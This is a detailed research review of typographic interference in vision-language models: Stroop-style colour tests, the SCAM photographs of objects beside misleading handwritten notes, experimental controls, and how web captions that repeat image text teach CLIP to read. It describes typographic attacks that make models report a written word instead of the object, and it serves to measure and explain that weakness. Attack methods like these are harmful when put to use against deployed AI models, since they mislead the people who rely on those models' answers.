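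Editing the word succeeded for 100% of the pairs tested, while editing the ink succeeded for 36.7%. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79, so swapping one ink colour for another changed the embedding relatively little.

The matrices show only a correlation. Words separate CLIP's embeddings more than inks do, and CLIP also follows words more than inks. Steering is an intervention, so it does show cause, but only that moving an embedding along a word direction changes which caption wins. This is unsurprising, because CLIP compares the embedding directly with the captions, and a vector taken from pictures of the word BLUE should bring any picture closer to a caption about BLUE. Steering doesn't show that CLIP gets the ink wrong because the word direction is strong. A more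 direct test would be to remove the word's vector from a picture of BLUE in red ink, without adding another, and see whether CLIP then answers "red".

The failure to steer ink is harder to interpret. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may miss colour information that CLIP spreads over more dimensions. They also say in the main text that they averaged over all images with a given ink, whatever the word, but in the appendix they mention only congruent images. If they used only congruent images, averaging could not separate the word from the ink, because the two always match in those images.

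### Models that answer in words

The same study tested six generative models released between 2022 and 2024 on the 100 images, using the question "What color is the word in this image?" On the incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never reported the ink color, and InstructBLIP reported it for 28.9%. BLIP-2 mentioned both cues in 31.1% of its answers, as in "The word BLUE is written in red". GIT sometimes named the word and sometimes the ink, and 18.9% of its answers matched neither. LLaVA named the ink for 54.4% of the images and was the only one of these five models to name the ink more often than the word.

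The researchers deliberately asked an ambiguous question, which could refer to the colour of the ink or the colour that the word names. The results are therefore hard to classify as failures. A model that answers "blue" to a picture of the word BLUE in red ink may have been unable to ignore the word, or may have interpreted the question as being about the word.

With the sixth model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, they varied the instructions. A long prompt that told it to ignore the written word and report only the ink produced 31.1% correct answers on incongruent images. A shorter one that asked for the ink colour without mentioning the word produced 60.0%. They then tried nine wordings, all asking for the colour of the ink or the letters, and the ink score ranged from 24% to 97%. These are four of them:

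| Core of the instruction | Ink answers |
|---|---|
| "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" | 97% |
| "Identify only the color of the ink used in the image" | 88% |
| "State the ink color of the letters" | 37% |
| "Ink color only" | 24% |

Teker and colleagues attribute the differences to clarity, saying that the clearest and most specific prompts did best. The wordings don't really support this. "Ink color only" is very specific but did worst, and the best prompt never mentions ink. No obvious rule separates the good prompts from the bad ones.

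If a model names the ink colour correctly 97% of the time under one wording but 24% under another, its vision encoder must be supplying the colour, and the lower score comes from which cue the model uses to answer. Changing the wording made little difference with CLIP. Arias and colleagues tried five caption templates on their coloured backgrounds, some about the text and some about the colour, and the share of ink answers stayed between 0.8% and 2.4%.

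### Why a larger study found so little interference

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about colour in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. They tested 47 models on 4,410 questions, including 488 ordinary Stroop items. On average, the models named the ink colour correctly for 96.8% of congruent items and 93.1% of incongruent ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They read the word correctly for 95.3% of congruent items and 93.8% of incongruent ones.

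The researchers also compared each model's accuracy on the two questions. Of 43 models with results for both, 37 had word and ink scores within five percentage points of each other. Only four did clearly better on the word. Yet the average gap across all 43 was 8.4 points in favour of the word, so those four must have done much worse on the ink, like CLIP.

The results differed when the team put misleading labels on images of objects, such as "skateboard" on a tennis racket, and asked either what the text said or what the object was. Of the 47 models, 35 scored more than five points higher on reading the text than on identifying the object, with average scores of 82.0% for text and 72.1% for objects. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for text, but it could also arise if the words were easier to recognise than the objects.

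Comparing congruent and incongruent items gives better evidence of influence. A conflicting word laid over an image reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 81.3%, while text blended into the surface of the object barely reduced it, from 86.4% to 85.1%. The largest drop, from 97.1% to 56.2%, came with labels that contradicted a property such as mood or style, for example "plain" on a fancy cake. The label may have more influence here because these judgements are less clear-cut than naming a colour.

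Differences in scoring don't explain why the two studies disagree about colour. Wang and colleagues gave their models two options, whereas in the other study contrastive models chose from ten captions and generative models answered freely. Guessing between two options would score 50%, but if the wrong option is the written colour, a model that always followed the word would score close to zero. The 93% score therefore indicates that most of these models chose the ink colour. Free answers to an ambiguous question can make a model seem to follow the word more than it does.

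The age of the models probably matters more. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 open models on images with two colour words each, asking for the ink colour of both words. The 32-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL, made no errors. But these models were also larger, and Hu's instructions were unusually explicit, telling the models not to read the words and specifying the exact form of the answer. Changing only the wording of the instructions can raise Qwen2-VL's score from 24% to 97%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from newer training.

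A separate study makes it unlikely that models fail because they cannot recognise the colour of text. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 15 models ordinary sentences in coloured type and asked them to pick the colour from four options. Thirteen scored between 89% and 100%, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 97.6% and GPT-5.2 at 99.6%. The other two, Pixtral-12B and GLM-4.5V, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. So most recent models name the colour of text well when the words' meaning doesn't conflict with it, and any drop on incongruent words is due to the conflict.

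The same models were much worse at identifying fonts, and the written word affected their answers more. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) introduced a font version of the Stroop test, in which the text spells the name of one font but appears in another, such as "Times New Roman" in Lobster. When Zhou and colleagues ran it, all the Qwen models scored 6.7%, the score expected from guessing among the 15 options. The researchers conclude that the models copy the name they read. The score alone doesn't prove this, because copying would give the same result as guessing if every name appeared once in every font, including its own. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 14.0% to 22.7% on neutral sentences but left it at 6.7% when the text named the wrong font.

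The results for colour and fonts together suggest that a written word has the most influence when a model recognises the competing visual feature poorly, as the pathway-strength model of the human Stroop effect would predict. But a further study found that this can't be the whole explanation.

The newest models with published results on a colour Stroop test appear to be GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is the Text?*, report results for 16 models, and ran the commercial ones in April and May 2026 for a revised version of the study. They compared typing the question into the prompt with printing it in the image above the coloured word. On their harder pairs of colours, the models gave the written colour as their answer this often:

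| Model | Question in the prompt | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.0% | 78.5% |

All 16 models followed the word more often when the question was in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B did so even though it named all 11 basic colours correctly on plain patches, so weak colour vision was not the reason. The model probably reads the image to find the question, then answers with another word it read there. This would still be a failure to select the right information, but because the task requires reading the image, it is weaker evidence that the models cannot ignore text.

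No model in the table named the ink colour correctly more than 12% of the time under either condition, so the low percentages in the middle column don't mean that the models got the ink right. Zhao and colleagues used 59 colour names, including "denim" and "puce". When they grouped the names into 11 broad colours, the models were right for 38.4% of the images with the question printed in them, and gave the written colour for 21.6%. Two studies can therefore report very different accuracy for similar behaviour if one uses finer colour categories than the other.

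### Two texts in the same place

In a Stroop image, the word and the ink color share the same strokes, but people can report either. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested a related skill with two texts that occupy the same space. Thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase, such as SORRY ROBOT, and soft shading behind them spells another, such as HAPPY HUMAN. Ten people read both phrases completely in 96.0% of 300 images.

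Six recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined phrase nearly as well as people did in most conditions, but none read more than 1% of the shaded phrases. Explaining the two layers and telling the models to disregard the outlines didn't help. With those instructions, the Gemini models usually returned two phrases, but the second was almost always wrong and often unrelated to the shading.

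When the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, the outlines vanished and the models could read the shaded letters. They read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded phrases, compared with 98.7% for people. As with ink colour, the models recognised a cue when it appeared alone but missed it when a stronger cue appeared in the same place.

Because both competing signals are text, this experiment bears on how well models can select one of two overlapping signals, not on whether they prefer text to other things. The gap between people and models was almost total, but part of it may come from the procedure. The participants had no time limit and could squint or lean back, which blurs the outlines much as shrinking the image does, while the models had to work with a fixed image. A model that could resize the image might do far better.

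### Errors and delays

Comparing models with people on the Stroop task is difficult because conflict mainly makes people slower, whereas CLIP can only make more errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the human effect as the practised pathway producing a response first. Even if this is right about people, neither cue could produce a response first in CLIP, because both pass through the same layers and contribute to one score at the end.

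One solution is to compare models' errors with people's errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 54 open language models, using an all-text Stroop task in which a written label replaced the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent items to 55.5% on incongruent ones. For people, who saw real inks, it fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, and people did so 4.2% of the time. The result concerns only prompt text, since the models received no images, but it indicates that this kind of interference can occur without a vision encoder.

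Another solution, which Wang and colleagues propose, is to treat a model's number of parameters as the equivalent of time. They compare their results with experiments in which people must respond at a set time after seeing the stimulus. With less than about 200 milliseconds, people can only guess. With a little more, they do well on congruent items but fall below chance on incongruent ones, because they have processed the distractor but not yet overcome it. After about 400 milliseconds, their accuracy on incongruent items recovers.

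The models showed a similar pattern on harder versions of the tasks, which added a second conflict. Small models performed at chance on all items, while larger ones scored above chance on congruent items and below chance on incongruent ones. On the ordinary versions, the conflict lowered small models' performance, but large models mostly overcame it. The below-chance scores are the most interesting result because a model that merely improved with size would not show them.

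But parameter count is a poor substitute for time. The human curve describes the same people with more or less time to think, while the model curve compares different systems, and the larger ones may also have had better training data and vision encoders. Size also doesn't reliably help models read typography. Zhou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better overall than the 32-billion-parameter one.

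The length of a model's written reasoning is a fairer measure because it varies from item to item within one model, as response time does within one person. Whether the two vary together seems to depend on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models wrote more on problems that took people longer, after correcting for the length of the problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found a similar match in arithmetic, where harder sums led to longer reasoning, and giving the models a larger reasoning budget didn't make the match closer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence for made-up words, although o4-mini did show one.

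None of these three studies used Stroop images. The obvious experiment is to give a reasoning model congruent and incongruent words and compare the length of its reasoning on the items it gets right. Longer reasoning on the incongruent words would be the closest equivalent so far to the human delay, though an imperfect one, because written reasoning is slow and deliberate and most of the human effect occurs within a fraction of a second.

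### How automatic the reading is

The first sign that a process is automatic is that it runs without intention. CLIP usually answers according to the written word even when every caption is about the ink colour. Older generative models also tend to give the word when asked about colour, though the question was often ambiguous. But in most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, the unwanted word lowered scores by only a few points.

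Those newer models also lack the human asymmetry between reading and colour naming, which is extreme in CLIP. Across the 47-model study, a mismatch between word and ink reduced accuracy by 3.7 points when models named the ink colour and by 1.5 points when they read the word, and neither drop was statistically significant. High accuracy may hide some interference, as it does in people, whose error rates alone would show almost no Stroop effect.

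There is almost no evidence for the second mark, that the process needs little attention. A transformer's attention weights are not a limited resource that a second task could use up. Psychologists reduce the Stroop effect in people by colouring a single letter or adding another word to the display. It would be easy to make similar images for models, but they would test how a model handles a changed picture rather than how much capacity reading takes.

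Models differ most in how well a prompt can stop the written word from influencing their answers. Rewording the captions barely affects CLIP. Qwen2-VL did worse when told to ignore the word than when simply asked for the ink colour, which looks like a failure of suppression, but a different question raised its accuracy to 97%. Zhao and colleagues found that explaining the Stroop trap in the prompt cut the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that gave the written word from 44.5% to 4.0%. Its accuracy rose only from 0.5% to 3.0%, so most of those answers were replaced by other wrong ones, though with 59 colour names to choose from, the model had little chance of being exactly right.

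Hu provides the best evidence that a model can suppress a written word. People do better on an incongruent word when the previous word was also incongruent, which psychologists take as a sign of increased control. Twelve of Hu's 13 models likewise gave the ink color of an incongruent word a higher probability when it followed another incongruent word. Hu warns that the first conflict may only have made the task clearer, since a congruent word doesn't show whether the answer should be the word or the ink. But Hu also found a group of features in the language model of InternVL 3.5 4B that were more active after a conflict. Switching them off raised errors on incongruent words from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after an incongruent one. Congruent words were hardly affected, so in this model the features seem to help keep the written word from becoming the answer.

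## Tests with misleading words on photographed objects

In a photograph of a clock with a sticky note beside it, the word and the competing cue are in different places, unlike in a Stroop image. A model could therefore read the note and still report the clock. SCAM, which Westerhoff and colleagues published in March 2026, is the largest collection of real photographs for testing this.

Nine people took the photographs. Each photograph shows an everyday object next to a handwritten note with an unrelated English word or phrase, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The 1,162 images cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words, some of which, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter to a self-driving car.

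The researchers also made two altered copies of every photograph. For one set, NoSCAM, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour. For the other, SynthSCAM, they typed the word back onto the note in a standard font, matching the original ink.

The models had to choose between the object and the written word. For contrastive models, the researchers averaged each label's embedding over 32 caption templates and took the label closer to the image's embedding as the answer. They asked generative models "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the two labels as options (a) and (b), in random order.

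### What the controls rule out

NoSCAM shows the same scenes and notes as SCAM but without the misleading words, so a drop in accuracy from NoSCAM to SCAM can't be due to an object being hard to recognise or partly hidden by the note. The drop could still be due to the presence of any writing, whatever it says.

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested that possibility on 600 images from SCAM and two similar collections. They edited only the misleading text and put the same questions to two generative models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. Average accuracy was 88.9% without the text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Edits that changed or removed what the text said raised it to 86.6%.

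The second group contains five edits. Two replaced some or all of the text with meaningless characters or symbols. The other three substituted a vaguer word, deleted the text or covered it with a blank patch. Even if those three restored accuracy completely, the two with meaningless text must have averaged about 83% to produce the overall figure, so letter-like marks alone do little harm to accuracy.

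When researchers paste a word onto an existing picture, the word can cover something useful, such as the badge on a car. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues avoided this in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) by putting the text on white strips added above and below the picture.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used a different control, a pasted word that names the object in the picture. They subtracted a model's error rate with this matching word from its error rate with a misleading one. This removes any effect of the sticker itself, but the matching word may also help the model, so the difference can include that help as well as the harm from the misleading word. Stroop tests have the same drawback when they compare incongruent items with congruent ones instead of neutral ones.

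| Comparison image | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same note with the writing covered | The object is hard to recognise, or the note hides it |
| Same word in a printed font | Only handwriting has the effect |
| Word in a white margin | The text covers useful detail |
| Sticker naming the real object | Any sticker with a word has the effect |
| Meaningless characters in the same place | Any letter-like marks have the effect |

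Mohammad and Younis's measure, based on digitally edited pictures, also predicted which models SCAM's handwritten notes would mislead. Across nine models not used to design the measure, the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Susceptibility to written words therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model across different sets of images.

### Results for contrastive models

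Westerhoff and colleagues tested 111 models, 99 of them contrastive. On average, the handwritten word lowered the contrastive models' accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the printed word lowered it by 36. These are some of the results for both types of model:

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B (ViT-B-32) | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
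| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

OpenAI's CLIP scored 33.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Failure to recognise the object can't alone explain a score that low, so CLIP must have been following the word.

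Training data made a large difference to accuracy. The researchers compared models with the same encoder design, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. All of them scored about 98% or more with the writing covered. With the handwritten word visible, OpenAI's version scored 39.7%, a version trained on the open LAION-2B collection scored 69.2%, and one trained on CommonPool, another large set of web images and captions, scored 88.7%.

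These three also differ in how much training they had, but one comparison holds the amount of training constant. In that comparison, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 71.2% when the training set included only the CommonPool pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave high similarity scores. Using a susceptible model to select training data seems to make the new model susceptible too.

The preprint of *SCAM* (2025) lists results for every model, including some with very little training. A small CLIP model trained on 128 million examples scored 89.8% with the writing covered and 90.6% with the handwritten word visible. A model of the same design trained on 13 billion examples scored 98.9% and 79.3%. More training improved object recognition but also made the model susceptible to the word, presumably because it had learned to read. A high score on SCAM can therefore mean either that a model ignores the word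 or that it can't read it.

The effect of the encoder's design is less clear. Among models trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% with the handwritten word and CLIP models 69.0%, but there were only two of each. Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because small patches preserve the shapes of letters better. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% and its older ResNet models 35.8%, but most of that gap comes from the one transformer with 32-pixel patches. Without it, the transformers average 37.9%, and with printed words the ResNets do slightly better. A contrastive model's parameter count had no noticeable relationship with its susceptibility.

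Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones, which take much more work to collect. For contrastive models, this holds for individual photographs as well as on average. The handwritten word misled a typical model in 359 photographs, and the printed word misled it in 341 of those plus 154 others. The match is looser for generative models. The handwritten word misled them in 325 photographs on average, and the printed word did so in only 201 of those.

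### Generative models and the size of the language model

The 12 generative models lost about 27 points on average with the handwritten word, almost the same as the contrastive models, so adding a language model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Losses among the generative models ranged from 59 points for a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 to under 3 for GPT-4o. One contrastive model, a multilingual SigLIP, fell only from 99.4% to 89.7%, a loss close to that of the generative model Claude Sonnet 4.

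Westerhoff and colleagues attribute much of the variation in susceptibility among generative models to the language model, and say that larger language models make them less susceptible. In the two families they tested at three sizes, only the largest model brought an improvement. LLaVA-1.6 did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion than with 4 billion.

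The tested versions of LLaVA differ in more than size. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists Vicuna as the language model in the 13-billion-parameter version and Hermes-Yi in the 34-billion one. These models come from different developers and were trained differently, and either difference could account for the jump.

Other results also count against a simple rule about size. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision scored 71.0% on SCAM, well below LLaVA's 34-billion version. On Cheng and colleagues' own test, a misleading word lowered the score of MiniGPT4-v2, whose language model has 7 billion parameters, by 5.5 points, compared with 16.3 for the largest LLaVA. Qraitem and colleagues found MiniGPT-4 hard to mislead too, and suggested that this was because it reads text poorly.

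The largest version of LLaVA-1.6 was the least misled, and it is also the best at reading. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, LLaVA-1.6 scored 63.8% with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, 66.9% with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and 69.3% with the 34-billion-parameter language model. Poor reading therefore can't explain the largest version's resistance to misleading words, which is what one would expect if it uses written text more selectively.

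Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether a more robust vision encoder would also help. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder that lost 25 points on SCAM when used alone, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new version scored 45.5% with the handwritten word visible, worse than the original's 54.7%. But it was also less accurate with the writing covered (89.7%, compared with 97.2%), so the new combination may have trained badly. They used one small language model and did no tuning, so the result shows only that a more robust encoder doesn't reliably make the whole model more robust.

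The newest closed models in these object tests appear to be GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o lost so little accuracy on SCAM that the test may not be hard enough to distinguish the leading models of late 2026. But the newer GPT-5.2 still made errors of this kind in Zhao and colleagues' Stroop tests, so the problem has not gone away.

### Which early findings still hold

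*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021), the first follow-up to the 2021 apple experiment, used a series of single pictures. When Noever and Noever wrote "bee" on an apple, CLIP labelled it a bee with over 98% confidence. Writing "beetle" had the same effect, although "beetle" wasn't among the available labels. They concluded that CLIP tends to "read first, look later", but their pictures show only which cue determines the label, not the order in which CLIP processes the word and the object.

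They also noticed that the word "bike" in small letters on a picture of a Model T Ford made CLIP less certain without changing its answer, while larger words did change it. Larger text also did more harm in later tests with many more images. Cheng and colleagues printed wrong labels on 500 ImageNet photographs and gave them to LLaVA-1.5, whose accuracy fell from 81.2% with 3-pixel letters to 40.0% with 15-pixel ones. Faint text did little harm. In SCAM, too, accuracy falls as the note takes up more of the photograph.

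The choice of word also affects how much a model is misled. Qraitem and colleagues tested this on pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. A randomly chosen wrong label lowered GPT-4V's accuracy from 72.7% to 66.0%, but a label that CLIP rated as similar to the right one lowered it to 38.9%. People, too, experience more interference from words close in meaning to the right answer. The larger drop may also have a simpler cause, since two similar breeds of dog are hard to tell apart by sight and even a weak influence from the text is enough to change the answer. SCAM uses unrelated words, so it probably underestimates how much a well-chosen word would mislead the same models.

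A more recent result suggests that the text's effect depends mostly on whether it could answer the question. Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text in 1,810 images with text that varied in whether it was relevant to the question and whether it fitted the picture. When the text was irrelevant, accuracy was nearly as high as with no text, and whether the text fitted the picture made little difference. When the text was relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower if it didn't fit the picture than if it did.

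### The missing label

As with the apple and its note, a sceptic could object that these tests offer no correct answer. The contrastive models in SCAM had to choose between "clock" and "taxi", and none of the 32 templates mentions a written word. "Taxi" is defensible because the word is in the picture.

Cheng and colleagues provide the main evidence for this objection. They gave CLIP 500 photographs with a wrong label printed on them and two captions, "an image of" the object or "an image of" the printed word. They then added two captions that said the word was written on top of the picture. The added captions raised accuracy by 30 points for a smaller CLIP model and 58 points for a larger one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the first two captions didn't contain enough information and that CLIP's vision encoder is not at fault.

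The experiment shows that the embedding still contains information about the object, but not that CLIP distinguishes the object from the written word. For a photograph of a cat with "dog" printed on it, the caption "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it" names both things in the picture, while the closest competing caption names only the dog, twice. CLIP could score the first caption higher just because it mentions both. The experiment didn't test a caption with the roles reversed, "an image of a dog with a word cat written on top of it". If CLIP scored that caption just as highly, it would have detected a cat and a dog without distinguishing which was the animal and which was the word.

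Better captions also have a practical limitation, because whoever writes them has to know what the misleading word is.

The objection is weaker for generative models. "What entity is depicted in the image?" has a correct answer even when there is a note in the picture, and GPT-4o gave that answer 96.8% of the time. Some questions avoid the problem altogether. When Cheng and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 how many objects a picture showed, printing a wrong number on the picture reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 40.0%, although the printed number did not change how many objects there were and the right number was among the options. A wrong colour word reduced accuracy on questions about an object's colour from 89.5% to 59.5%.

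Yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a TV?" also have a correct answer whatever the text says. Mohammad and Younis put such questions to 30 models. In each test, they added a sentence to at most half of the images, denying that a visible object was there. When they chose a model by its confidence, its error rate was more than 40 points higher than the best model's, so the chosen models had probably got most of the affected questions wrong, with high confidence. A lack of correct options can't explain this result, but it isn't directly comparable with SCAM, because the added text was a full sentence rather than a label, and a model might take it as information about the picture.

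### Seeing the object and reporting the word

A model that answers "taxi" may have failed to recognise the clock, or it may have recognised it and still reported the word. SCAM's two-option format can't always distinguish these cases. A score of 58% could come from a model that follows the word in 42% of the photographs and recognises the object in the rest, or from one that recognises the object in 16% and guesses in the other 84%. A test with free-form answers could count answers that repeat the written word separately from other mistakes.

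Other evidence suggests that most of these models do register the object. All the LLaVA models in SCAM use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 as their vision encoder. On photographs with the handwritten word, that encoder was correct 33.9% of the time when its output was matched directly against captions, while the largest LLaVA was correct 84.9% of the time. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information to identify the object in most of the photographs. The patch vectors that LLaVA's language model receives may also preserve more information about the object than CLIP's class token does.

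Models also identify many more of the objects when asked to describe the picture before answering. When Cheng and colleagues did this with InstructBLIP, its accuracy on photographs with a wrong label rose from 66.4% to 89.2%. LLaVA-1.5 first lost 62.2 points on the same task, but only 11.3 when they asked it for two rounds of description and told it that written text should not affect the answer. A model that had never registered the object could not have recovered it this way. The models still chose their final answers from a list of options, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would name the object without being offered it.

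Warning a model about misleading text helps much less than having it describe the picture. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, the results hardly changed. Qraitem and colleagues told four models to ignore the text, which helped GPT-4V most and LLaVA a little, but made InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 worse. Describing the picture may work better because it puts the object into words, which the language model can use alongside the written label.

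Instructions can also act earlier, in the vision encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. On ImageNet pictures with the wrong class name printed across the middle, an instruction to ignore the text improved object recognition, and a different instruction made the embedding represent the text. An ordinary CLIP encoder takes no instructions, so any selection between word and object has to happen after encoding.

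## How captions that repeat written text train models to read

Many web captions repeat words that appear in the image. A shop's caption for a mug often includes the slogan on the mug, and the caption for a book cover nearly always includes the title. A contrastive model learns by matching images to captions, so it can succeed on these pairs by matching letters, without recognising anything else in the picture.

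### Why matching captions rewards reading

Suppose a training batch contains the cover of a novel called *Salt Road*, with the title printed over a photograph of a lighthouse. The cover's caption is "Salt Road by Ann Bell". The batch also contains two other captions, "A lighthouse on a rocky coast" for a holiday photograph and "Red running shoes" for a shop's picture.

CLIP calculates the similarity s between the cover and every caption, then turns the similarities into probabilities as it does when classifying. The training loss is small when the cover's own caption gets a high probability:

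loss = −log( e^(100 · s_own) / Σ_j e^(100 · s_j) )

With invented similarities, the loss for a model that recognises objects but can't read, and for one that can also read, might be:

| | Cannot read | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "Salt Road by Ann Bell" | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Similarity to "A lighthouse on a rocky coast" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to "Red running shoes" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the right caption | 0.2% | 98% |
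| Loss | 6.0 | 0.02 |

Recognising the lighthouse more clearly would bring the cover closer to the lighthouse caption, which is the wrong match, so training would push the two apart. When another caption in the batch describes the pictured object, the objective therefore rewards reading and also teaches the model to give that object less weight. CLIP's batches are so large that this could happen often with common objects.

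Reading also works for books the model has never seen. A model that can match the letters on a cover to those in a caption can match any title, but it couldn't infer from a picture of a lighthouse that a novel is called *Salt Road*.

### How often captions repeat the image

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) made the first large-scale count of such captions. They ran a text-recognition program on the 1.99 billion images in LAION-2B, the open dataset behind many CLIP models, and compared the words it found in each image with the image's caption. They call a caption a parrot caption if it shares at least one word with the text in its image. In one example, "Flute is my super power Tote Bag", the first five of the seven words are printed on the bag, so 71% of the caption's words appear in the image.

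| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Images that contain text | 54.6% |
| Images that share at least one exact word with their caption | 33.4% |
| Caption words printed exactly in the image | 15.4% |
| Caption words printed in the image, by fuzzy matching | 30.5% |

Exact matching misses a word whenever the program misreads a letter. Fuzzy matching allows for such errors but can pair different words with similar spellings, so the true share of repeated words is probably between the two figures.

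These counts don't measure how often reading is the only way to match an image to its caption. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, checked this by hand for 500 LAION pairs. In 20.7% of them, the written text was the only thing in the image related to the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the picture fitted the caption. In 9.8%, the text was irrelevant to the caption, such as the name of a website, so reading it wouldn't help with matching. With a sample of 500, the first figure is uncertain by about four percentage points, but pairs where reading the text could help were clearly much more common than pairs where the text was irrelevant.

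The imbalance resembles people's much greater practice at reading words than at naming colours.

### How much the text adds to a CLIP score

To find out how much CLIP's scores depend on the text in images, Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION images, filling each area from its surroundings. They used a version of OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between each altered image and its original caption. Painting over any part of an image could lower the score, so as a control they also painted over areas where text appeared in other images.

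| Image | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Contains text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control for shared words | 0.334 |

Removing the text lowered the score by 0.029 more than the control did. When CLIP classifies, a difference of that size changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about 18. Removing only the shared words had nearly the same effect as removing all the text, which suggests that the repetition matters rather than the mere presence of writing. But some images scored higher without their text, presumably because it had nothing to do with the caption.

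### When CLIP selects the data for later models

LAION's developers collected image-caption pairs from the web and discarded those that OpenAI's CLIP scored below 0.28. Because CLIP learns to read, it gives higher scores to pairs whose captions repeat text in the image, so more of those pairs pass the cutoff. Models trained on the selected pairs get even more practice at reading, and developers can use those models to select more data, which creates a feedback loop.

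The scores above show that this could happen but not how much difference it made. Every pair in LAION-2B had passed the cutoff, and the mean score without text, 0.297, would still have passed. The text would have made the difference only for pairs whose pictures would have scored below the cutoff without it.

CC12M's developers selected pairs by rules rather than by CLIP score, and a comparison with that dataset is consistent with the loop. Lin and colleagues found text in 37.1% of CC12M's images, and 6.2% of its caption words appeared exactly in the image, less than half the share in LAION-2B. But CC12M's rules may have removed repeated text for other reasons.

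The tests with handwritten notes provide more direct evidence, since selecting the training data by CLIP score made otherwise similar models easier to mislead. The results in *SCAM* for different selections from the CommonPool dataset show that filtering in general was not the cause:

| Selection from CommonPool | Accuracy with handwritten word |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 88.7% |
| Basic filtering | 90.1% |
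| Images similar to ImageNet classes | 91.0% |
| Captions that overlap with ImageNet classes | 91.8% |
| LAION's filter, which includes a CLIP score | 79.2% |
| CLIP score alone | 71.2% |

The two filters that use a CLIP score produced the two most susceptible models. LAION's original filter used a smaller version of OpenAI's CLIP, which is 60.8% accurate on the same photographs, while the filter in the last row used a larger version, which is 40.1% accurate. Filtering with the more susceptible CLIP therefore produced the more susceptible model. With a larger pool and a larger encoder, the filter in the last row again lowered accuracy, from 74.7% to 57.6%, but LAION's filter made no difference. The effect therefore depends on the filter and the scale, and two filters are too few to establish a rule. A model's high accuracy may also just mean that it reads poorly.

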